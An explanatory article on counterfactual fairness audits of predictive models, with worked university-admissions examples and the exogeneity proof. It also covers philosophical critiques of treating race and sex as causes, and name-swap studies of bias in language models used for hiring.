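# Counterfactual fairness audits: when observed group data can stand in for interventions

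## What a counterfactual fairness audit compares

A counterfactual fairness audit tests whether a predictive model would have treated people differently had they belonged to another group, such as another sex or race. Universities, employers, lenders and courts use such models to score applicants and defendants. The audit uses methods from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would happen if something changed. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus et al., 2017) gave the definition that later work starts from.

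A counterfactual fairness audit is hard because group membership may affect everything else in a person's file. Had a woman been a man, her test scores, job history and address might also have been different, and nobody has a record of what they would have been. Sometimes the records of actual men can substitute for this missing data, at least for women as a group if not for any particular woman, and much of an auditor's work is finding out when they can.

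Suppose a university admits applicants based only on a test score, and the cutoff is 65. Let A be the sensitive attribute, which is the group membership under audit (here 0 or 1), and let X be the features, which are the non-sensitive information the model may use (here only the score). The university rejected an applicant from group 0 who scored 60. Would it have admitted the same applicant if they had been a member of group 1?

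Legally required bias audits can compare selection rates between groups rather than decisions about one person. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, DCWP (2023), requires the audit of an automated hiring tool to calculate the selection rate for each sex and each race or ethnicity. Auditors then divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. If the university admits a third of group 0 and two thirds of group 1, group 0's ratio is 0.5, which is below that threshold. But the ratio doesn't show whether the applicant who scored 60 would have received a different decision as a member of the other group. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, objects to group figures because candidates contest their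 own rejections and reviewers reconsider particular cases, while a ratio describes only the population.

### Where the scores come from

To answer the applicant, the auditor needs an account of how scores arise. A structural causal model supplies one. It is a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, so that with one attribute and one feature it contains an equation of the form

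X = f(A, U).

U is the exogenous noise, the unobserved background factors that the model does not explain. The word "noise" is slightly misleading, since U may include most of what matters about a person. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) build a small model of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in which gender influences the choice of department and the department influences the decision. One noise term represents an applicant's natural inclination towards science, and another represents the impression the applicant left at interview.

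For the university with the single test, suppose the equation is

X = 60 + 8A + U,

where U equals −10, 0 or 10 with equal chance and is independent of A. Members of group 1 score 8 points higher on average, perhaps because teachers expect more of them and coach them accordingly. U covers the rest, from talent to a bad night's sleep.

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and leaves the other equations and each person's noise unchanged. Setting A to a' gives each person the features X(a') = f(a', U). In the example, X(1) = 68 + U for every person, whatever their actual group.

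This notation distinguishes three distributions that are easily confused in everyday language. The observed distribution, P(X | A = a'), describes the features of people in group a'. The interventional distribution, P(X(a')), describes the features the whole population would have if everyone were set to group a'. The counterfactual distribution, P(X(a') | A = a), describes the features people in group a would have had in group a'. All three use the same function f with the same input a', and differ only in whether the noise comes from group a', the whole population, or group a.

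That difference can be large. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic with two treatments, where a patient's age, U, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to the others. A patient recovers on treatment 0 if U is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if U is below a lower threshold, say 0.3. No patient does worse on treatment 0, and some do better. Yet in the clinic's records nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of them are too old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. If everyone got treatment 0, 40% would recover, against 30% if everyone got treatment 1, so the ranking in the records is reversed. Of the patients who got treatment 1, half would have recovered on treatment 0. Treatment 0 therefore has an observed recovery rate of 0%, an interventional rate of 40%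 and a counterfactual rate of 50%.

An auditor reviewing an applicant's rejection needs a counterfactual quantity, because the decision has already been made. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) explains that interventional questions typically concern the effects of an action on future outcomes, while counterfactual questions concern how events that have already happened might have gone otherwise.

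### Fairness to a person and parity between groups

Write Ŷ for the model's prediction or decision, and Ŷ(a') for the prediction a person would get after an intervention that sets A to a', with the features recomputed. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features x and group a, every other group a' and every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a') = y | X = x, A = a).

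Both sides condition on the same evidence about the same person, shown after the vertical bar, and only the group set by the intervention differs. The comparison uses probabilities because the evidence may not determine the person's noise, so the prediction in the other group may have a distribution rather than a single value.

Demographic parity is a simpler condition. A predictor satisfies it if predictions have the same distribution in every group:

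P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1).

Demographic parity compares the members of one group with the members of another, so both the condition after the bar and the people change. This makes it a criterion about groups, whereas counterfactual fairness is a criterion about individuals because it compares each person with a counterfactual version of that same person.

A rule can satisfy demographic parity and still violate counterfactual fairness. If the university admits only applicants who score 70 in group 0 and 58 in group 1, a third of each group gets in, so demographic parity holds exactly. But the admitted applicants have U = 10 in group 0 and U = −10 in group 1. Anyone with either of those values would get a different decision in the other group, and that is two thirds of all applicants. Kusner and colleagues raise this concern even about averages under intervention, which can be equal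 when a rule discriminates strongly against half the individuals and equally strongly in favour of the other half. Researchers dispute how much parity reveals about counterfactual fairness, but the two definitions are distinct.

Kusner and colleagues warn against reading "treats individuals alike" as "treats people with equal scores alike". A score of 70 requires a U of 10 in group 0 but would require a U of only 2 in group 1. Two applicants from different groups who both score 70 would therefore be different people in the model, and neither would be the other's counterfactual.

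The definition is also strict because it counts every route by which the attribute reaches the prediction. In the Berkeley model of Plečko and Bareinboim, gender affects the decision only through the applicant's choice of department. If a woman would have received a different decision because, as a man, she would have applied to a different department, the decision still violates counterfactual fairness. Anyone who considers the choice of department a fair basis for different outcomes may find this too strict, and Kusner and colleagues offer a variant in which the analyst specifies the unfair routes and exempts the others.

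### Working out one applicant's counterfactual

Given the equations, the computation takes three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction.

In the abduction step, the auditor infers the noise from what they know about the person. The rejected applicant has A = 0 and X = 60, so 60 = 60 + 8·0 + U, which gives U = 0. In the action step, the auditor replaces the equation for A with A = 1. In the prediction step, the auditor recomputes the features from the altered equations, keeping the inferred noise, which gives X = 60 + 8·1 + 0 = 68.

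So the applicant would have scored 68 in group 1 and passed the cutoff of 65. The rule treats this person unfairly even though it doesn't use A, so removing group membership from the university's files would not make the rule fair.

Suppose the university instead subtracts the 8 points from the scores of group 1 and applies the same cutoff to X − 8A. Substituting the equation for X gives 60 + U, which does not depend on A. The applicant now scores 60 and is rejected in either group, so the decision is fair under the definition. The same steps give the following results for all possible applicants.

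| Noise U | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 | Cutoff of 65 on X | Cutoff of 65 on X − 8A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 50 | 58 | rejects either way | rejects either way |
| 0 | 60 | 68 | admits only in group 1 | rejects either way |
| 10 | 70 | 78 | admits either way | admits either way |

The plain cutoff admits a third of group 0 and two thirds of group 1, and all of the difference comes from the middle row. An auditor may also want to summarize the individual results. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) uses a "positive switch rate", the share of originally negative decisions that turn positive in the counterfactual. Under the plain cutoff, this rate is one half for group 0, because the rejected applicants had 50 or 60 and only those with 60 would have been admitted.

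The fairness of X − 8A follows from a general result by Kusner and colleagues, who prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the sensitive attribute does not cause, directly or through other variables. A does not cause U, and X − 8A recovers U. They also show that, for a linear model with X = αA + βU and an outcome Y = γU, ordinary regression makes this correction if A is included as a predictor. Regressing Y on X and A gives coefficients of γ/β and −αγ/β, so the prediction reduces to γU. With α = 8 and β = 1, this equals γ(X − 8A). Regressing Y on X alone gives an unfair predictor. In this model, A does not affect Y; if it did, regressing Y on both X and A would no longer give a fair predictor.

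The same method works on real files, which hold more than one score. Kusner and colleagues applied it to a survey of 21,790 American law students. They fitted equations that predict entrance-exam scores and earlier grades from race and sex, then kept only the residuals, the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. They used these residuals to predict first-year law grades. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every variable and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. Using only the residuals therefore made the predictions modestly less accurate.

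Sometimes abduction leaves more than one possible value of U. If the university had recorded only that an applicant from group 0 scored 60 or more, U could be 0 or 10 with equal chance, and the score in group 1 would be 68 or 78 with equal chance. The remaining steps are the same, but they use a distribution over U instead of a single value.

A simpler procedure skips the causal model and edits the input. Barach proposes such an audit for hiring software: the auditor sets the protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the advantaged group, holds the merit features fixed, and checks whether the candidate's new score changes the decision. This requires only access to the software, but Barach acknowledges that it answers a narrower question, whether the software's own use of those inputs changed the decision. On the university's two rules, with the test score counted as merit,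 the audit gives the wrong result for both. The plain cutoff ignores A, so editing A changes nothing and the unfair rule passes. Under the cutoff on X − 8A, an applicant from group 0 with a score of 70 gets in. Changing A to 1 while leaving the score at 70 lowers the adjusted score to 62, so the fair rule fails, even though that applicant would have scored 78 in group 1. A similar problem appears in Barach's results, where correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio, but not to the legal threshold, because the features labelled as merit still correlated with group membership.

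### What the auditor can see

Everything so far assumes that the auditor knows the equation. In practice, the auditor has a file of applicants' groups, scores and decisions, which is a sample from the observed distribution. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, point out that in general nobody can sample from the other two distributions. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem showing that the observed distribution alone almost never determines the counterfactual one, however many records the auditor has.

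In the university example, a different causal structure can reverse the verdicts without changing the data. Suppose teachers treat both groups alike, but applicants come from two regions. Everyone from the north belongs to group 1, everyone from the south belongs to group 0, and northern schools add 8 points to scores. With C for region, 1 for north and 0 for south, the equations are A = C and X = 60 + 8C + U. The data are the same as before, with scores of 50, 60 and 70 in group 0 and 58, 68 and 78 in group 1. But an intervention on A now leaves region and schooling unchanged, so the applicant who scored 60 would also have scored 60 in group 1. The plain cutoff is therefore fair, the cutoff on X − 8A is unfair, and Barach's edit of the input would have given the correct verdict on both.

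The Berkeley figures raise the same difficulty in real data. Men's admission rate exceeded women's by 14 percentage points. In the model of Plečko and Bareinboim, being male raises the chance of applying to a science department by 0.2, and applying to one raises the chance of admission by 0.7. The product, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, accounts for the whole gap with no direct influence of gender on the decision. A model in which admissions officers favour men by 14 points and department plays no part yields the same gap. Recording the department helps to separate these two models. But according to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), causally different admissions processes can produce the same joint distribution of all the recorded variables, and then no criterion computed from that distribution will distinguish them.

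Experiments would not remove the problem entirely, even if someone could run them. Suppose the noise in the original equation changes sign in group 1, so that people score 60 + U in group 0 and 68 − U in group 1. Because U is as likely to be 10 as −10, every group figure stays the same, both in the records and under intervention. But the applicant who scored 50 would have scored 78 in group 1 instead of 58. An auditor could reasonably dismiss this model as odd, since whatever holds a person back in one group has to help in the other, but the grounds for dismissing it would have to come from outside the data. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same distribution, observational or interventional, so once a model has passed the available tests, they regard the rest of it as conjecture.

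An auditor who guesses the causal model can easily guess wrong. Valério and colleagues note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 possible causal graphs, and the auditor must also choose equations to go with the graph. Those equations can give impossible results. De Lara and colleagues took a standard additive model of the law-school data, of the same form as 60 + 8A + U, and computed what black students' marks would have been had they been white by adding a constant to each mark. Some of the resulting grade averages were above 4.0, the highest possible.

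The auditor may not need to guess as much about the group as a whole. Under the original equation, members of group 0 would have had scores of 58, 68 and 78 in equal shares if they had been in group 1, and those are exactly the scores in the file for group 1. The match depends on exogeneity, the condition that no feature causes the sensitive attribute and that the attribute's noise is independent of the features' noise. That condition fails in the version with two regions, even though the file is the same.

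## Deciding what it means to change someone's race or sex

The applicant who scored 60 has two possible counterparts in group 1. The first also scored 60 and differs from the applicant only in group membership. The second scored 68, because the auditor added the 8 points that members of group 1 gain from coaching. With a cutoff of 65, only the second is admitted, so the auditor has to choose between them before telling the applicant anything. Barach's edit of the input uses the score of 60, while counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, uses 68.

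Discrimination claims involve the same choice. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, study the "comparator", the real or imagined person from another group whose treatment serves as the benchmark for the complainant's. In their example, a university grants tenure based only on the number of publications. Clara, who has 12 papers, is denied tenure and files a claim of sex discrimination. Mike also has 12 papers and was denied tenure, so if he is the comparator, Clara's claim fails. But Clara is a mother, and parenthood tends to reduce female researchers' publications more than male researchers'. If the auditor estimates that loss at six papers, the right comparator is Vincent, who has 18 papers and tenure, and her claim succeeds. The comparison with Mike keeps all else equal, while the one with Vincent changes what needs to be changed, in this case the number of papers. Álvarez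 and Ruggieri do not claim that either comparison is better.

How an auditor defines a change of race or sex can greatly affect how much discrimination the audit finds. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) simulated 5,000 applicants to a bank that approved loans for anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeded $225,000. The simulation lowered women's salaries by an average of $15,000 and also lowered their balances. For each of the 1,712 women, the researchers compared the rejection rate among the 15 women most like her with the rate among 15 men. They found 55 possible cases of discrimination when they chose men whose finances resembled the woman's own, and 288, including all of those 55, when they first recomputed her salary and balance as if she were a man and chose men who resembled that result.

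In the 233 additional cases, the women in the comparison groups had average salaries of about $86,300 and balances of about $24,700, for a score of roughly $210,000, which is below the cutoff. The bank rejected 92% of these women and 99% of the men with similar finances, so the all-else-equal comparison showed no sign of discrimination. The men who resembled the women's counterfactuals had an average score of about $240,000, and the bank rejected 5% of them. The researchers wrote the penalty into the data, so these figures do not estimate what real banks do.

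The purpose of the audit can help settle which comparison to use. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 passage on employment law in which the US Supreme Court described a test that changes "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. Read literally, that test points to Mike as the comparator. Alvarez and Ruggieri had in mind the European Union's rules on indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. For their loan test, Vincent is the more relevant comparator.

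### Swapping names on identical résumés

An auditor can run the all-else-equal comparison on hiring software without a causal model. They make two copies of a résumé, put a distinctively Black name on one and a distinctively White name on the other, and submit both. In real applications, names are correlated with schools, addresses and job histories, so any of these could explain a gap in decisions. In the audit, every résumé appears once under each kind of name, so the name is independent of the other inputs by design, and only the name can explain a difference between the two decisions.

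Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that this independence determines which effect the researcher measures, rather than being a basic requirement of sound method. Suppose a researcher gives invented arrest files to prosecutors and asks whether they would press charges. For a valid comparison, the researcher must assign the files to prosecutors at random, but race doesn't have to be independent of the rest of the file. The researcher could make files marked Black more likely to list a long criminal record, as long as every combination of race and record occurs, and still recover several different effects by weighting the responses.

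Write h(a, x) for the average decision on a file with group a and features x. Leavitt's all-else-equal effect is

Σ [h(1, x) − h(0, x)] ρ(x),

where the sum runs over all possible features and ρ is one distribution of features used for both groups. The within-race effect is

Σ h(1, x) q₁(x) − Σ h(0, x) q₀(x),

where q₁ and q₀ are separate distributions, each representing the features typical of one group. Under the university's plain cutoff, the all-else-equal effect is zero, because applicants with the same score get the same decision in either group. If q₁ and q₀ are the groups' actual scores, the within-race effect is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Leavitt found a similar divergence in real data from an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning: Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates by the within-race measure and showed no such preference by the all-else-equal measure.

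Name-swapping audits measure the all-else-equal effect, and can do so at a large scale. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 large language models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real US job postings, making 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, job history, age and sex, and differed only in the candidate's name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview, and they turned off random variation in the answers.

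The answers of the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, were yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. Human employers showed a 1.6-point gap in an earlier field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and these gaps remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. On sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

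An employer can't judge one application for the first time under two names, but software can, so in the same audit Gao and colleagues observed both decisions for every profile. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different decisions in 1,396 pairs (5.8%). In 953 of these it accepted only the profile with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different decisions in 15% of pairs, about five times its average gap of 3.01 points. Some of these differences may be due to the particular names rather than race, since two White names might also have received different decisions.

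Auditors also have to decide which features count as part of the signal of race or sex. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made female and male versions of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Five language models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, estimated a salary for every version. In all ten combinations of model and recruiter, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In a follow-up on 300 résumés, the researchers varied the wording separately. Where name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. An auditor who treats self-description as a feature separate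 from sex would exclude the part due to wording.

These salary results favour men, whereas most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women when choosing whom to interview. The tasks and cues differed, so the findings don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim about language models and sex. The format of the question can also matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a name-swapping study by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and whether they asked for ratings or rankings mattered about as much as the names.

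A name-swap test changes the name on a finished résumé. If earlier employers turned a woman away because of her sex, her job history is shorter, and both copies of the résumé show that shorter history. Hiring software may treat the two copies identically and still pass on the effects of earlier discrimination.

### When the change happens

Specifying when the hypothetical change happens makes the choice clearer. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, consider two possible times for the change in the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues used. If an applicant's sex had been different from birth, their college grades and entrance-exam score might have been different too. If it had changed only at the moment of application, those results would already have been on record. Fawkes and colleagues argue that recomputing the grades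 makes little sense in the second case, so the auditor should change the recorded sex and leave everything earlier as it was.

An auditor who uses the law-school model of Kusner and colleagues has to describe a change of sex that comes before the applicant's grades and exam scores, such as one at birth, because the model recomputes both. The auditor therefore can't explain counterfactual fairness to a rejected woman by saying that the school would have made the same decision if the same application had come from a man. That explanation changes the applicant's sex only at the moment of application and keeps her grades and scores fixed.

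The change can also happen at a date in between. The university's applicant scores 68 only if the change comes before the coaching. A change halfway through school might add fewer than 8 points. Clara keeps her 12 papers if the change happens on the day she applies for tenure, but might have more if it happens before she becomes a parent. The auditor should state the date along with the result, because a rule can pass for one date and fail for another.

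If the change is set at an early date, the applicants on file may be a selective sample, because someone born a different sex might never have applied to law school. With race, it is also unclear what a change at birth would include. Fawkes and colleagues point out that in the United States a child's race is associated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. If the auditor changes only the child's race, the result is a child with an unusual upbringing for the new group. If the auditor changes the family's circumstances too, it is hard to distinguish race from its social setting.

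### Whether race and sex are separate from their effects

Some critics think this difficulty undermines the whole method. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to modularity, a basic assumption of causal models that intervening on one part of a model leaves the other parts unchanged. To apply this to sex, the modeller has to separate sex from its supposed effects, such as career goals or choice of department. They argue that many of these "effects" are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, X in the equation X = f(A, U) includes some of what makes up A.

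Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is religion. They argue that attending Sunday Mass and believing that Christ rose from the dead are part of being Catholic, not effects of it, just as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. Suppose a modeller treats them as effects anyway, drawing an arrow from "Catholic" to each, and then intervenes so that all Catholics attend a Saturday service at a synagogue instead of Sunday Mass. By modularity, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd, because changing a central practice for everyone changes the religion.

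They say the same about the Berkeley admissions data, where women and men applied to different departments partly because people regard mathematics as a male subject. In their view, that association is part of what sex means socially. To estimate how Berkeley would treat women if women and men applied to mathematics at equal rates, a modeller imagines a society without that association and assumes that sex otherwise works as it does now.

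Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that without these social facts there would be little reason for an audit. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This may be irrational and unkind, but it differs from sex discrimination because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were routinely steered away from mathematics, earlobes would become a category worth protecting. A model that reduces sex to a bodily trait therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination a special kind of wrong.

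Kohler-Hausmann had earlier made a similar case about race in a 2019 article, which Leavitt quotes. She concluded that race cannot be an "isolated treatment" in a causal model, so the effect of race cannot define racial discrimination. Fawkes and colleagues cite this work and a 2021 paper by Kasirzadeh and Smart as challenges to the idea that counterfactuals about race make sense.

Changing what needs to be changed answers part of the objection. Álvarez and Ruggieri propose it in response to Kohler-Hausmann because a comparator like Vincent accounts for the effect of the complainant's sex on her career, which a comparator like Mike does not. But the auditor still calculates Vincent's 18 papers by treating sex as a separate cause of publications, a step Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

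The objection is strongest against models that change a social pattern for everyone, as in the Berkeley example. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that we can easily imagine one individual changing, such as a Catholic who stops attending Mass, while the religion stays the same. An audit of one applicant likewise leaves society as it is. The auditor still has to decide which facts about that applicant make up group membership and which are its consequences, and can't determine this from the applicant's file.

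### Ways around the objection

Sen and Wasow (2016) proposed that researchers treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements such as name, neighbourhood and schooling, and study one element at a time. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, apply a similar idea to school exams. On the 1987 SAT, a US college entrance exam, about 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a mathematics question about basketball. It's unclear what it would mean for a girl to have taken the test as a boy, so Suk and Lyu suggest asking how she would have done with a typical boy's exposure to sports. Test writers can act on the answer by changing the setting of the mathematics question.

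This gives the auditor something definite to change, but the result is an effect of exposure to sports, not of sex as a whole. The elements may also be inseparable. Mossé and colleagues illustrate the critics' worry with a man named Jamal who attended Howard, a historically Black university. If someone changes his race to white but keeps his name and degree, these no longer have the same social meaning. Mossé and colleagues conclude that the proposal doesn't solve the problem of modularity.

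Weinberger (2022) proposes that racial discrimination occurs when signals of race cause worse treatment. Signals are variables that reliably track race, such as a name on a résumé. This account suits audits of hiring software, which receives only text, and it provides a rationale for name swapping. Mossé and colleagues consider it inadequate too. Its use in counterfactual fairness audits is also limited, because changing the signals in Clara's tenure file would not add a paper to it. An auditor can therefore use signals to study the decision, but not what happened to the applicant beforehand.

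Leavitt rejects the premise, shared by Sen and Wasow and their critics, that a causal effect must hold all else equal. Membership in a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, so it can stay fixed while neighbourhood and criminal record vary. A researcher can then compare how the same prosecutor responds to a Black arrestee in a poor, largely Black neighbourhood and to a White arrestee in a rich, largely White one, and count the whole difference as an effect of race. This keeps the social content of the category. But the two arrestees are different people. The method can therefore show how a decision-maker responds to race as it exists in society, but not what would have happened to a particular applicant if their race had been different.

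Mossé and colleagues instead keep race as a cause and describe it at two levels of detail. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say that it pecked because the object was crimson or, more simply, because it was red. The simpler description works because the exact shade makes no difference to the bird. Changing crimson to cyan has the same effect as changing scarlet to turquoise. In the same way, they treat race as a simpler description of many detailed facts about a person. Changing someone's race means changing some of those facts, just as turning a red object blue means changing its shade.

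The simple description works only if different ways of making the same change have roughly the same effect. The university's plain cutoff fails this condition. If changing the applicant's group means changing the name on the form, the score stays at 60 and the university still rejects the applicant. If it means changing how teachers treated the applicant, the score rises to 68 and the university admits them. There is no single effect of group membership to report until the auditor specifies which detailed facts the change includes. Mossé and colleagues accept this and want auditors to state such assumptions openly so that others can challenge them on moral and factual grounds. Their framework is a good answer to the claim that race cannot be a cause in a model, but the auditor must still decide which change to model.

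A more radical option is to leave the person's group unchanged and use backtracking counterfactuals, as Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) do in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*. The auditor imagines a different outcome and works backwards to the background conditions that could have produced it. Because the auditor does not intervene on the attribute, all the equations stay the same and the method does not rely on modularity. The auditor does have to specify which background conditions a person could have changed and how likely each alternative is.

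In an example from Bynum and colleagues, an employer hires every majority applicant but hires minority applicants only if their qualifications are above a threshold. Suppose qualifications follow a standard normal distribution in both groups and the threshold is the average, zero. The minority hires then have average qualifications of about 0.8, compared with 0 for the majority hires. Bynum and colleagues call this unequal opportunity, and an auditor can detect it without asking what anyone would have been like in the other group.

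The same method works on the university's rules. Suppose U represents preparation that applicants could have changed. Under the plain cutoff, opportunity is unequal because members of group 0 get in only if U is 10, while members of group 1 get in if U is 0 or 10. Under the cutoff on X − 8A, opportunity is equal because everyone needs a U of 10. Counterfactual fairness gives the same results in the original version of the example, where group membership caused the 8-point difference.

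They disagree in the version with two regions, where northern schools caused the 8 points. There the plain cutoff is counterfactually fair, but the backtracking result is the same as before because members of group 1 still get in with less preparation. An auditor who doesn't know what caused the 8 points can still use the backtracking result, but can't use it to tell the rejected applicant whether group membership made the difference.

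Backtracking also requires the auditor to judge what counts as opportunity. If the auditor compares test scores instead of preparation, the cutoff on X − 8A no longer looks equal, because it admits members of group 0 who score 70 and members of group 1 who score 78. Bynum and colleagues also note that, in their hiring example, the qualifications an employer measures may partly reflect unequal access to resources.

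## When observed group data equal the counterfactual data

If the change of group comes before the coaching, the university's auditor needs the scores that members of group 0 would have had in group 1. If the sensitive attribute is exogenous, the auditor can use group 1's recorded scores, as a group, in place of those counterfactual scores.

### The exogeneity assumption

Let U_A be the noise in the equation for A, and let U be all the noise in the equations for the features. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues define A as exogenous relative to X if

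1. U_A is independent of U, and
2. no feature is a direct cause of A.

The independence condition rules out hidden causes that A shares with the features, and the other condition rules out features that cause A. If both hold, group membership is as if randomly assigned, so an auditor can't learn anything about the rest of someone's background from their group.

The assumption fails in the two-region version of the university example, because region determines both an applicant's group and the quality of their schooling. If the university records region as a feature, this violates the condition that no feature causes A. If it doesn't, region is part of the noise in both equations, which violates the condition that U_A and U are independent.

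De Lara and colleagues describe the condition on features as ancestral closure. In general, ancestral closure means that the auditor treats every cause of a sensitive attribute in the causal model as sensitive too. When A is the only sensitive attribute, this means that no feature causes A. Fawkes and colleagues explain why Kusner and colleagues require ancestral closure. If a child's race were sensitive but the mother's race were an ordinary feature, a model could discriminate by the mother's race and still count as fair.

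Many causal models make a stronger assumption than exogeneity, that all the noise terms are independent of one another. Suppose the university's file contains a test score and a school grade, and poor health lowers both. The noise terms for the score and the grade are then dependent, so the stronger assumption fails. Exogeneity can still hold, as long as health is unrelated to group membership. Fawkes and colleagues point out that methods for separating fair from unfair routes generally rely on the stronger assumption.

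Exogeneity requires U_A to be jointly independent of all the features' noise terms, not just each one separately. Suppose two coin tosses determine two features, and a person belongs to group 1 exactly when the tosses differ. Neither toss alone reveals the group. But in the observed data, the two features always match in group 0 and never match in group 1, even though changing a person's group would change neither feature.

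### The proof

De Lara and colleagues start by reducing the equations for all the features to a single one. They can do this if the model is acyclic, meaning that no variable causes itself through a chain of other variables. Suppose the school grade depends partly on the test score:

X₁ = 60 + 8A + U₁

X₂ = 0.5X₁ + 2A + U₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₂ = 30 + 6A + 0.5U₁ + U₂, so both features are now functions of A and noise alone. With more features, the auditor takes them in causal order and makes the same substitution each time. The result is a function F such that

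X = F(A, U) and X(a') = F(a', U),

where X is the whole list of features. The function is the same in both cases because an intervention on A leaves the features' equations as they were.

Proposition 10 of De Lara and colleagues states that if A is exogenous, then for all groups a and a',

P(X | A = a') = P(X(a')) = P(X(a') | A = a).

The observed, interventional and counterfactual distributions are therefore identical. To prove this, note that A depends only on U_A, because no feature causes it. Since U_A is independent of U, so is A. The observed distribution then turns into the interventional one in four steps:

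1. P(X | A = a') = P(F(A, U) | A = a'), because X = F(A, U).
2. This equals P(F(a', U) | A = a'), because A has the value a' for everyone in the group.
3. This equals P(F(a', U)), because U is independent of A and so has the same distribution in the group as in the whole population.
4. This equals P(X(a')), by the definition of X(a').

The counterfactual distribution takes three:

1. P(X(a') | A = a) = P(F(a', U) | A = a), by the definition of X(a').
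2. This equals P(F(a', U)), again because U is independent of A.
3. This equals P(X(a')), which completes the proof.

In the university's original equation, scores in group 1 are 68 + U, and U has the same distribution in both groups. An auditor who trusts the assumption can work out what share of group 0 the plain cutoff would have admitted if its members had been in group 1, without knowing that group membership adds 8 points. That share equals the share of group 1 that the cutoff did admit, which is two thirds.

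The result can also be used to check fitted causal models. The additive model of the law-school data assumes that race is exogenous. If the model fitted the data, the grades it computes for black students as if they had been white would have the same distribution as white students' actual grades. The impossible grades above 4.0 therefore show that the model doesn't fit perfectly. In practice an auditor has only a sample from each group, and a small sample gives a rough estimate of the distribution even when the assumption is correct.

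### The same condition without the noise

Ignorability means that X(a') is independent of A for every group a'. That is, the features people would have in group a' have the same distribution whichever group they are actually in. Equivalently, the counterfactual and observed distributions are equal for every pair of groups.

To see why, take the people who are already in group a'. Setting their group to a' changes nothing, so X(a') = X for them. This is the consistency rule, and it gives

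P(X | A = a') = P(X(a') | A = a').

If the counterfactual distribution P(X(a') | A = a) equals the observed distribution P(X | A = a') for every a, then X(a') has the same distribution in all groups, so it is independent of A. Conversely, if X(a') is independent of A, its distribution in group a equals its distribution in group a', which by consistency is the observed distribution P(X | A = a').

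Fawkes and colleagues compare ignorability to a randomised trial. When patients are randomly assigned a drug, researchers can use the treated patients to learn how the untreated patients would have fared on it. For the law-school data, ignorability means that if the men who applied had been born female, their college grades and exam scores would have looked, as a group, like those of the women who applied. Sex was not randomly assigned among the applicants, and Fawkes and colleagues doubt that ignorability holds in these data.

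Exogeneity implies ignorability, but ignorability can hold without it. Suppose everyone would score 60 + U in group 0, where U is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10 in both groups. If placed in group 1, people actually in group 0 would score 68 + U, while those actually in group 1 would score 68 − U, because of a hidden factor associated with group membership. That factor is part of the noise, so A is not exogenous. But both sets of people would score 58, 68 and 78 in equal shares in group 1, so the observed group data still match the counterfactual data.

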